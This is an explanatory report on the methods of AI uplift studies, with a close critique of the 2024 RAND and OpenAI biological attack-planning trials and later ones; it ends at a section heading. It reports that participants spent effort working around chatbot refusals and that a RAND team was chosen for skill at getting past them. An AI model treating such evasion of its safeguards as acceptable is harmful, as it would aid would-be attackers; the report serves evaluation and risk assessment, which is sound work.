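# How participants' tool skill, training and time limits affect AI uplift studies

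## What uplift studies measure, and how skill, training and hours change the result

An AI uplift study is an experiment that estimates how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants an AI model and the rest only ordinary tools, usually the internet, then compare their scores on the same task. Uplift is the difference in performance between people with AI access and comparable people without it. Some studies measure productivity, such as how fast programmers work. Others examine misuse, such as whether a chatbot would bring an untrained person closer to making a biological weapon. In misuse studies, researchers substitute a harmless task for the dangerous one.

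Measured uplift can be zero or negative, because AI access can leave performance unchanged or lower it. The word "uplift" implies improvement, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer for the same reason, but keep it because people who work on AI policy and evaluation have settled on it.

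A more common way to test a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers without a human user. This gives a model-alone score. In an uplift study, a person uses the model to do a task, so the result also depends on the person. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of laboratory participants who do not know that they can upload pictures of their experiments to a chatbot. The model will not help them troubleshoot from pictures, however well it can read them.

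### Who runs the studies and which decisions they inform

Universities, independent research institutes, government bodies and AI developers all run uplift studies. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people with first-hand experience of such studies, who discussed 16 of them. All but one were randomised trials with at least two groups. Six concerned biology, and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse by an attacker. The median study had 110 participants, and the range was from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for proprietary or security reasons.

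The results inform decisions about releasing AI models. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates such models. The policies METR has studied use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability such as being able to help someone develop a biological weapon. The policies commit the companies to evaluating whether a model is getting close to a threshold.

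Some of these thresholds are defined in terms of uplift. According to the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Anthropic similarly commits to keeping at least a fixed package of classifiers, access controls and security controls in place once its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

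Uplift studies also have a role in regulation and policy. Developers who sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to evaluating their models for each systemic risk, and to deciding whether to go ahead with a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) among the evaluations that developers can use for this. Policy papers also cite individual trials. For example, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a laboratory trial of 153 novices run by the research organisation Active Site.

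OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from a model's help to a weapon. Everyone who designs an uplift study makes two such assumptions, intentionally or not, about how skilled that person is with AI and how long they are prepared to work.

### The parts of a study

The AI arm is the group with AI access, and the control arm is the comparison group. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the AI arm could use several language models at will, while the control arm had only the internet. The work was done on a computer, which is what "in silico" means, and could take up to 13 hours. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, took place in a wet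 lab, a laboratory for hands-on biology. It gave one group ChatGPT o1 plus the internet and the other the internet alone.

An "internet only" control arm is hard to arrange because search engines now mix AI answers into their results and participants can open a chatbot at home. Any AI help that reaches the control arm shrinks the measured difference between the arms. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably could not get the drug even if they tried. McCaslin and colleagues report that some researchers define the control condition as online resources at the level of 2023 to deal with this problem.

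Researchers randomly assign participants to the arms, so that people's enthusiasm or talent for AI doesn't affect which arm they end up in.

Tool proficiency is a person's skill at getting useful work out of AI models and combining them with other tools. It covers asking good questions, noticing bad answers and knowing when to use a search engine instead. It is separate from knowledge of the task's field. A novice is usually a participant with little or no training in that field. OpenAI's threshold refers to anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* refers to people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments. Neither definition mentions AI, so a study can use the same description for biology novices who have used language models every day for years and those who have never used one.

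Several of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted thought that performance in the AI arm depends significantly on participants' skill with the AI tool. Many had watched participants use the AI less than the researchers expected, and some had seen the reverse, where participants forgot they could also search the web. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same question after six months of learning. This is an experienced person's expectation rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible.

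Onboarding is the instruction and practice with the tools that participants get before the measured task. It can be a ten-minute video or several days of supervised work. The hour cap is the maximum working time a study allows each participant, and published accounts often omit it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, describing what is missing from the reports developers publish with their models, asked, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

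Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. When engineers test a model without study participants, they do all the eliciting. In an uplift study, participants do much of this work, so their skill with the tool limits how much of the model's ability they can apply to the task. A good scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory or a sequence of steps, can raise that limit. McCaslin and colleagues mention a tool that feeds live video from the laboratory bench to the model. With it, participants would not have to think of taking a photograph.

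In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that every study include at least three conditions: people alone, people with AI, and the AI alone. If the AI scores 70 alone and people working with it score 50, they aren't getting the model's full performance, and more training might help. If people with AI score no better than the AI alone, they may just be passing on its answers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues also ask designers to specify in advance, and where possible vary, the scaffolding, participants' familiarity with the model, and their chances to learn through repeated use.

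### Uplift as a function of skill and hours

Let Y be the outcome that a study measures, such as a score or a count of finished steps. Let s stand for a person's tool proficiency and h for the hours available. Uplift for people of that skill, with that much time, is

U(s, h) = E[Y with AI] − E[Y without AI],

where E means the average over people with skill s who have h hours. Averages are necessary because nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice, once with AI and once without. The control arm supplies the missing half of the comparison. If Y is 1 for a completed task and 0 for an incomplete one, U is the difference between the two completion rates.

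A study does not estimate the whole function. It estimates one average of it, over the people who happened to take part and at the cap H that the researchers happened to set:

study result = Σ p(s) × U(s, H),

where p(s) is the share of participants with skill s. A risk assessment needs a different average,

risk-relevant uplift = Σ q(s, h) × U(s, h),

where q(s, h) is the share of likely adversaries who have skill s and h hours to spend. The two agree if the participants resemble the adversaries and have similar time, or if skill and hours make no difference to uplift. Otherwise they can be far apart, and nobody has a direct measurement of q.

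The adversaries' side of the comparison also changes over time. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished how well people use AI for a task today from what safety teams usually care about, which is how well people would do if the company launched the model and users spent the next few years getting better at it. In the notation above, p describes volunteers in the month of the study, while q describes adversaries over the life of the model, which has no fixed end if anyone can download the weights.

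*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for a well-scoped claim, with slots for the population and task, the form of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison condition and the study period. Two of these slots correspond to s and h, which a sentence such as "the model provides no significant uplift" leaves out.

Researchers do not all express uplift in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues define it as performance with AI divided by performance without it, because a ratio has no units and can be compared across tasks with different scoring. However, a ratio does not show the starting level. A rise from 1% to 4% correct and a rise from 20% to 80% both give a ratio of 4, while the differences are 3 and 60 percentage points. Ratios are also unstable when the control arm scores close to zero, which can happen when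 hard tasks have short time limits.

### Confounders, effect modifiers and bundled treatments

People in this field use "confound" for three problems that have different remedies. An invented example keeps them apart. Imagine a task with a maximum of 100 points, and suppose that 80% of the available volunteers have low tool proficiency and 20% have high proficiency. Without AI, the low-proficiency people average 30 points and the high-proficiency people 35, since those who are good with chatbots tend to be good with search engines too. With AI, the averages are 32 and 55. AI access is thus worth 2 points to a low-proficiency person and 20 points to a high-proficiency one. A study with the 80:20 mix in both arms finds

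0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 points.

A confounder is a factor that differs between the arms and affects the outcome, so that an observer mistakes its effect for the AI's. Suppose researchers let volunteers choose their arm, and many AI enthusiasts choose the AI arm. Half the people in that arm then have high proficiency, compared with a tenth in the control arm. The AI arm averages 43.5 points and the control arm 30.5, so the apparent uplift is 13 points. However, AI raised the AI arm's average by only 11 points. That arm would have scored 2 points higher than the control arm even without AI, because its members are more capable on average.

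Randomisation balances tool proficiency between the arms on average, along with motivation, general ability and any unmeasured traits, but the arms of a small study can still be unbalanced. If 40 participants, 8 of them highly proficient, are split at random into two arms of 20, the proficient people will divide six to two or more unevenly nearly one time in four. If six of them land in the AI arm, the measured uplift will be 8.4 points, although the true average is 5.6. The standard precaution is to measure AI skill beforehand and randomise separately within each skill level, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for studies with fewer than 500 people.

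An effect modifier is a factor that changes the size of the AI's effect, even when it is balanced between the arms. In the earlier example, with an 80:20 mix in both arms, the result of 5.6 points is accurate for these volunteers. But if every adversary of interest has high proficiency, a risk assessor needs the figure for proficient users, which is 20 points. For any other mix, the average gain is 2 + 18q points, where q is the proficient share, so the gain is 11 points if half of the adversaries are proficient and 2 if none are. A study that screened out regular chatbot users to get "real" novices would also have found a gain of 2 points.

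A study can correct for a difference in proficiency between its volunteers and the adversaries by measuring proficiency, reporting the uplift at each level, and reweighting the levels to match the adversaries. This assumes that a proficient volunteer gains about as much as a proficient attacker would. Recruiting more participants does not correct the difference, since ten thousand volunteers with the same 80:20 mix would still give a very precise estimate of 5.6. Randomisation does not correct it either, because it only determines which arm each volunteer goes into. Reweighting requires enough proficient participants, and most studies are too small. At the median size of 110 in Paskov and colleagues' sample, an 80:20 mix puts about eleven proficient participants in each arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that testing whether an effect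 differs between groups takes roughly four times the sample needed to test for the effect itself.

How hard this is also depends on the significance threshold, and methodologists disagree about where to set it. The same guidelines recommend 0.005 for claims of new causal effects, to protect a young field against false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety work a missed effect is worse than a false alarm. They would keep the conventional 0.05, use samples large enough to give at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and be lenient about corrections for testing many hypotheses. For a small subgroup of skilled participants, the choice of threshold can nearly decide the result, because even a large gain among eleven people per arm will often not be significant at 0.005. Vaccaro and colleagues' priorities seem better suited to deciding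 whether a model is safe to release. They also object to reading "no significant difference" as "no difference", and ask researchers with a null result to test whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

Low proficiency and low use are difficult to tell apart in the final average. The standard analysis, intent-to-treat, compares everyone assigned to the AI arm with everyone assigned to the control arm, whether or not those in the AI arm used the AI. This is the right way to preserve the benefit of randomisation, but it averages participants who gave up on the chatbot after ten minutes, with a gain of about zero, together with participants who used it all day. Logs of how much each participant used the model show how many barely used it.

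The last of the three problems is the bundled treatment, in which the AI arm receives something besides AI. Suppose the researchers want to raise proficiency, so they give the AI arm a short course on prompting. The instructor draws the examples from the task's field, and participants pick up knowledge that would raise anyone's score by 3 points, with or without a chatbot. The study finds an effect of 8.6 points, where access alone would have produced 5.6. Randomisation worked and the arms were equal at the start, so 8.6 is a true causal effect, but it is the effect of AI access and the course combined.

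McCaslin and colleagues warn about this kind of leak and suggest giving the AI-tool training to both arms, so that the 3 points appear in both and cancel. The drawback is that people in the control arm sit through a course on tools they may not use in the study, and some of them may go home and use the tools. A more expensive design has four groups, with and without AI and with and without training, and can separate the value of the AI, the value of the course and any extra value from having both. None of this is a reason to skip the onboarding. Most of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that a study of how dangerous a model could be at worst should train its participants or recruit people who already know the tools. If the question is what a newcomer can do with a chatbot and an afternoon of instruction, then the combined effect of the two is the right thing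 to measure, and the report only needs to state that this is what the study measured.

### How an hour cap changes the result

Time limits matter partly because participants have to learn the tool and do the task in the same hours. In another invented case, people in the control arm complete 1 unit of work an hour from the start. People in the AI arm complete nothing in their first 10 hours, while they learn to work with the model, and 1.5 units an hour after that. If the cap is h hours, and h is above 10, the control arm completes h units and the AI arm completes 1.5 × (h − 10). The AI arm's total minus the control arm's is 0.5h − 15, which is zero at 30 hours and negative under any shorter cap.

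| Hour cap | Control arm, units | AI arm, units | Difference | Who has finished a 100-unit task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | nobody |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | −5 | nobody |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | nobody |
| 80 | 80 | 105 | +25 | AI arm only |
| 110 | 110 | 150 | +40 | both arms |

The people and the model are the same in every row. Researchers who stop at 20 hours find 15 units with the AI and 20 without it, so they correctly report that the AI slowed people down. Those who stop at 80 hours find 105 units with the AI and 80 without it, so they also correctly report that it sped people up by nearly a third.

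In many misuse studies, completing the task matters more than partial progress, because a half-built weapon doesn't work. Suppose that the task needs 100 units and that only completion counts. The AI arm finishes after 10 + 100/1.5 hours, or about 77, and the control arm finishes after 100. If the time limit is below 77 hours, nobody finishes and the measured uplift is zero. Between 77 and 100 hours, everyone in the AI arm finishes and nobody in the control arm does, which is the largest difference a study can record. From 100 hours on, everyone finishes and the uplift is zero again. Real participants work at different speeds, so completion rates would climb gradually, but the gap would still be widest at time limits that most AI users can meet and most control participants cannot.

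An hour cap can therefore hide uplift, as the 30-hour cap does, or reverse its sign, as the 20-hour cap does. It can also exaggerate uplift. With an 80-hour cap and a pass-or-fail measure, a saving of about 23 hours becomes the difference between certain success and certain failure. The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose is then infinite, because the control arm's completion rate is zero. They treat an infinite ratio as a sign that AI has made a previously incapable person capable, but the control participants here were already capable and needed only 20 more hours to finish.

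The right cap depends on how long an adversary would keep going. The upper rows of the table describe someone with only a fortnight of evenings, while someone with a year has far more time than even the bottom row allows. For the person with a year, the AI saves 23 hours but does not change whether they finish. This assumes that people without AI keep making progress at a steady rate. If they got permanently stuck at 60 units, the AI arm would still finish at hour 77 and the control arm never would, so the uplift in completion would be as large for an attacker with a year as for one with 80 hours.

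The effect of onboarding depends on the hour cap. Suppose the researchers put the 10 hours of learning before the clock starts, so that the AI arm works at 1.5 units an hour throughout. With a 20-hour cap, the AI arm now produces 30 units instead of 15, against the control arm's 20, so a loss of 5 becomes a gain of 10. The head start is worth 15 units at any cap above 10 hours. That doubles the AI arm's output at 20 hours but adds only about a seventh at 80 hours. Skill therefore matters most in short studies, and a study with a low cap and no onboarding is the most likely to miss an effect that a practised user would get. Whether the learning hours should count again depends on whether the adversary has already done that learning, as people who use AI all day at work have.

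The direction of other time effects is harder to predict. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists novelty as a threat. People with a new tool may try harder for a while and then lose interest, so a short study would overstate the benefit of AI. It also notes that a session of an hour or two cannot show whether people build lasting skill or come to depend on the tool. McCaslin and colleagues note that what novices can learn with AI may differ greatly between days and weeks or months, and that developers may not have months before a release. Participants on modest pay may also stop well before the time limit, and McCaslin and colleagues think that proper incentives can greatly affect performance.

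### Unfinished attempts as censored data

When a participant reaches the time cap without finishing the task, the researchers learn only that the task takes that person longer than the cap, not how much longer or whether the person would ever have finished. Statisticians call such an observation censored. In a trial with an 80-hour cap, that participant's time should be recorded as "more than 80 hours", and an analysis that substitutes something simpler can go wrong in many ways.

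Suppose five people in a control arm attempt a task under that cap. One finishes after 50 hours, one after 70, and three are still working at 80. If the analyst drops the unfinished attempts, the average time is 60 hours. If the analyst enters 80 for each of them, it is 72. Both figures are too low, since the three people needed more than 80 hours each. The analyst can score the three as failures if the claim includes the time limit. "Two of five finished within 80 hours" is true, but "three of five cannot do it" goes beyond the data. In the invented 100-unit task, the 80-hour trial shows only that no control participant finished. The result would be the same whether they needed 20 more hours, which a patient adversary could put in, or would have been stuck for good.

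Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and their methods also work here. A Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of participants who have finished by each hour, and each estimate takes into account those who are still working. A curve for each arm shows when the AI begins to help and whether the gap between the arms is growing or shrinking near the time limit, but not what would happen after it.

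The method also assumes that people leave the data for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. A time limit that applies equally to everyone meets this condition, but quitting early usually doesn't, because someone who quits in frustration at hour 30 was probably doing worse than those who stayed. If more such people quit the control arm than the AI arm, and the analyst drops them from the analysis, the control arm looks better than it was and the measured uplift shrinks.

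Recording partial progress recovers some of the information lost when a time limit stops people before they finish. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favoured measuring sub-tasks for this reason, since completed steps are informative even on a long task that few people finish. In the invented example, the two arms' counts are equal at 30 hours, but an hour-by-hour record would show the AI arm progressing 1.5 times as fast as the control arm, and an analyst could see that it was about to take the lead. This inference assumes that the remaining steps resemble the earlier ones. If most people fail at the last step, a lead in the early steps may never result in a finished task.

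## The first attack-planning studies by RAND and OpenAI

In January 2024, OpenAI and RAND, an American policy research organisation, each published a study of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. Participants wrote plans or answered questions but did no laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), describes an earlier test in which three groups of students without scientific training questioned chatbots about such an attack. That test had no control arm, so it could not show whether the chatbots helped more than the internet alone. The RAND and OpenAI studies both had control arms, and neither found a statistically significant uplift.

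Both studies tested models from 2023, and later models and trials have made their results outdated. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk class for biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI later put ChatGPT Agent in that class, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that language models can bring people with limited bioscience training to expert level or above. Anthropic's later trials with PhD biologists are better evidence on experts than the two early studies. Reviews, including *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* in September 2026, still cite those studies. Readers have also drawn conclusions from them about who gains most from AI, but the data support these conclusions only weakly.

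### RAND's three-person cells

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 45 researchers played malicious groups in 15 "cells" of three people. RAND supplied 27 of the researchers and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, supplied 18. The main comparison used 12 of the cells, called "red cells". RAND wrote four scenarios, each with a fictional attacker, and gave each scenario to three red cells. One of the three had only the internet, one had the internet and a model the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name the models.

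The suggested mix for a cell was one strategist, at least one person with biology experience and one with language-model experience. A typical red cell therefore had both field knowledge and tool proficiency, but usually in different people. The cells had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours, for a maximum of 240 hours on each plan. Their onboarding was a two-page introduction to AI assistants, covering conversation, context and prompting. The internet-only cells received it too, so any general benefit from reading it would cancel out. Two pages is very little preparation for such a long project, and members must have done most of their learning as they worked. The hours also varied in practice. Mouton and colleagues report that members had different deadlines and commitments, and that this contributed to differences between the plans.

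Four biologists and four security specialists scored each plan for biological and operational feasibility. On their 9-point scale, 1 to 3 meant untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. The main outcome, "viability", was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product). This penalises lopsided plans. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, but their ordinary average is 3. The scorers first rated the plans separately, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements and rated them again. The red cells' viability scores were as follows.

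| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than cells without one. A gap at least this large would occur 64% of the time if AI access made no difference (p = 0.64). LLM A cells scored 0.12 points above the internet-only cells (p = 0.87), and LLM B cells scored 0.56 points below them (p = 0.25). No plan reached the satisfactory range.

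The 36 people in the red cells produced only 12 plans, and the plan is the unit of analysis. The t-value in the report implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI access from a drop of roughly 1.2 points to a gain of roughly 0.8. Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. An observed difference of about that size would only just be significant, so the study would have missed a true effect that large about half the time.

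The report's main finding, that attack planning lay beyond the models' "capability frontier", is stronger than the evidence supports. Its conclusion is more careful, saying that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk" and that an attacker with more time, skill, resources or motivation might still benefit from a model. It acknowledges that the red cells may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, which could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that RAND's press release referred to the risk of an attack when the study had examined only plans.

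The debriefs suggest why the models helped so little. Participants spent effort dealing with the public models' refusals and checking the answers. Members of one LLM B cell said that the longer they used the model, the more fact-checking they had to do. The LLM B cell in scenario 1 said it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored lowest of the 12. RAND suggests that LLM B cells may have accepted inaccurate answers without checking them, but says the data are inconclusive. If so, more practice at spotting bad answers might have changed the result, and a two-page handout was unlikely to provide that practice.

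### The cells with a different mix of skills

RAND ran three extra cells on scenario 3. Two "crimson cells" had operational experience but little background in biology or language models. One used LLM A and scored 2.12, and the other used LLM B and scored 1.25, the lowest of all 15 cells. RAND added a "black cell" after seeing the red cells struggle to get useful help. Its members were very experienced with language models, including with getting past refusals, but had no biology or operational background. They used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all the cells.

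The black cell's score needs to be adjusted downward. The cell started and finished later than the others, only four experts rated its plan, and the plan did not go through the group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point leaves about 4.7, still well above the 3.57 of the next best plan for that scenario.

The black cell and the LLM B crimson cell had the same model, the same scenario and no biologists, yet their scores differed by 4 points. Mouton and colleagues reviewed the chat logs, spoke to the black cell's members and concluded that their skill with models had not influenced the result. The biological part of the cell's plan came mainly from careful reading of academic papers, and the operational part did not depend on the model either. People who are very good with chatbots may also be good researchers, which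 could explain the difference in scores.

The RAND researchers inferred that the make-up of a team caused more variation than access to a model did, and Walsh also concludes that it probably matters more. This is plausible for scores, but it doesn't show how skill changes uplift, because RAND had no crimson or black cell without AI. If the black cell would have written an equally good plan with a search engine, as its chat logs suggest, its uplift was zero. The crimson cells might have done even worse without a model, so their uplift could have been positive despite their low scores. With one or two cells of each kind, chance could also account for much of the gap. The extra cells are better evidence of how noisy the comparison was. When teams can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to AI, 12 teams are too few to find an effect of half a point.

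### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4, making four groups of 25. Everyone answered five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent, so that the answers would not together form a usable plan.

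OpenAI's study gave participants more substantial onboarding than RAND's. Gryphon Scientific ran a training session using material on language models that OpenAI had written. The session taught participants to ask for step-by-step reasoning and supporting evidence, and warned them that models invent facts. Participants could also try the models and ask staff questions. According to OpenAI, both arms received the training.

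Participants had up to 5 hours, and each task took about 20 to 30 minutes on average. Only two of the 100 participants failed to finish, and the median completion time was about 3 hours in both cohorts, so the limit cut off almost nobody. However, finishing only meant submitting an answer, and most people did so with nearly two hours to spare. On four of the five tasks, very few answers scored 9 or 10 out of 10 for accuracy. A longer session might not have changed much unless participants also had a reason to keep improving their answers, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers would not face a time limit and that its models had no browsing or data-analysis tools.

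Experts in the AI arm used a research-only GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students in the AI arm used a standard version with safeguards, equivalent to the public gpt-4-0613. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than experts without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time taken or how difficult participants thought the tasks were.

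Some features of the design could have hidden part of the AI's benefit. Participants in the AI arm did not have to use the model, and a small share never did. The accuracy score also discarded information about what the AI helped with, because anyone who missed a preliminary step got no credit for the more advanced steps that followed. As Walsh points out, a person with one early error could score about the same as someone who got everything wrong.

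### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI reported that none of the gains were statistically significant. It had compared the arms separately for each metric, task and cohort, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If the correction covered all 50 tests (five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts), each p-value had to fall below 0.001 instead of 0.05, which is very hard to achieve with groups of 25. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had looked only at total accuracy, without the correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". It did not specify whether it meant the experts, the students or both.

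The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the result in the footnote should have been presented as the main finding. The correction guards against chance findings when researchers test many unrelated hypotheses, but this study had one obvious question, whether access to a model makes people more accurate. He pointed out that experts with the model did better on all five tasks, which would happen by luck only once in 32 times if each task were a coin flip. He also noted that on one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 without it.

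His main objection is right, since a single planned test of overall accuracy would have needed no correction. The supporting arguments are weaker. The coin-flip figure overstates the evidence because the same people did all five tasks, so if the AI arm happened to contain better biologists, all five results would lean the same way. The result of 4 against 1 comes from the task with the most striking contrast. If those five high scorers had been divided between the arms by chance, at least four would have landed in the AI arm about one time in six.

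OpenAI does not appear to have answered Marcus directly. It had already argued in its report, as Vaccaro and colleagues later did, that missing a danger can do more harm than raising a false alarm. It also wrote that the research-only model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". That seems a fair reading of the data, unlike "no effect", which is how some readers summarised the study.

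### Whether experts gained more than students

The experts' accuracy gain was three and a half times the students', but the study can't show that expertise caused the difference. OpenAI randomised people within each cohort, not between cohorts, and the cohorts differed in much more than their knowledge of biology. Marcus nevertheless took the results to mean that people need expertise to benefit from AI, writing that experts "really do seem to be helped" while few students reached a worrying score.

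| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the field | PhD and professional wet-lab experience | At least one university biology course |
| Daily use of language models | Very few | About half |
| Model given to the AI arm | Research-only GPT-4 | Standard GPT-4 |
| Conversations with a refusal, by keyword search | About 1% | About 10% |
| Supervision | In person, with phones confiscated | Proctored, without those extra measures |
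| Accuracy gain | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness gain | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The difference in model version, rather than expertise, could entirely explain the gap. Students spent what OpenAI calls a "non-trivial amount of time" trying to work around the standard model's safeguards. The research-only model also wrote longer lists, gave more figures and cited sources more readily, though it invented some of them. However, the keyword search may exaggerate the difference in refusals. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to classify the responses, it found refusals or errors in 28 of the students' responses and 17 of the experts'.

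If practice with the tool were the main influence, students should have gained more than experts, because they used language models far more in daily life. OpenAI found no effect of prior use on accuracy, but the groups it compared were small, and using a chatbot every day does not necessarily make someone good at research with it. The training may also have narrowed the gap in skill. OpenAI says it gave the experts the research-only model partly to make up for their lack of familiarity, so the less proficient group had the more helpful model by design.

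Differences in supervision may also have affected the results. Participants in the control arm faced disqualification if they used AI, but only the experts had an in-person proctor and worked without their phones. If some students in the control arm used a chatbot anyway, the measured gain for students would be too small. There is no evidence that this happened, but many of the students used chatbots daily.

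Expertise may still have played a part. In a sample of conversations, experts asked more detailed questions and were presumably better at recognising wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that specialists will gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but the experts in OpenAI's study were no faster with GPT-4. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 matched experts who had only the internet, which suggests that novices could use its help.

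The 0.63-point difference between the two accuracy gains may also be entirely noise. OpenAI did not publish a significance test of it. If, for illustration, participants' average scores within each group had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 1.7 points for the experts' gain, from −0.6 to 1.1 for the students' gain, and from −0.6 to 1.8 for the difference between them. The difference would be significant at the 0.05 level only if the standard deviation were below about 0.8, which would mean unusually uniform scores.

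OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts because the students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than it had intended. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts gain more from AI, and it cannot show whether any extra gain came from the experts' knowledge or from the model they used.

RAND's result does not help settle this, and the two studies are less independent than they look. Gryphon Scientific helped design and run RAND's exercise, and supplied participants and two of the eight scorers. It also wrote OpenAI's tasks and scoring rubrics, ran the training and provided the lead grader. Peppin and colleagues found that Gryphon was involved in three of the four early studies they compared. Anything Gryphon overlooked when defining a good answer could have affected both RAND's and OpenAI's results, although its involvement does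 not make them wrong.

### Changes in later planning studies

OpenAI's next study, an evaluation for its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only version of GPT-4o. Researchers can therefore compare experts with novices on the same model, and compare the two versions among people with similar training.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta study that added the tools missing from the earlier studies. Teams of two had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack, and the AI arm used Llama 3 models that could search the web, retrieve documents and run code. Meta also found no significant uplift. Better tools do not guarantee a larger effect, though six hours gave participants little time to learn to use them.

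Brent and McKelvey recruited no participants for *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by RAND. They questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. This seems to contradict RAND's earlier result, but the models were newer and Brent and McKelvey did the questioning themselves. Their dialogues show what a model can supply to someone who knows what to ask, but without a control arm they do not show how much better that person would do than with the internet alone.

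*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger planning trial run by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most domains, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a relevant degree, which kept their field expertise within a narrow range. The trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The researchers measured help with a new plan by comparing people with and without the model. To measure help with an existing plan, they had one group write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second. No group revised without the model, so the second measure also includes any improvement from the extra day of work.

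Small samples remain a problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a trial of whether an unreleased model helped novices plan an attack more than Kimi K3, another developer's model. The result was not statistically significant, and the report mentions a small sample and a significant outlier. It still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but a comparison of two models cannot establish that by itself, since both could help equally. If the outlier was a high score, it would be most useful to find out whether that participant was a better researcher, like RAND's black cell, or better at using the model.

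## Wet-lab trials with novices at Los Alamos and Active Site

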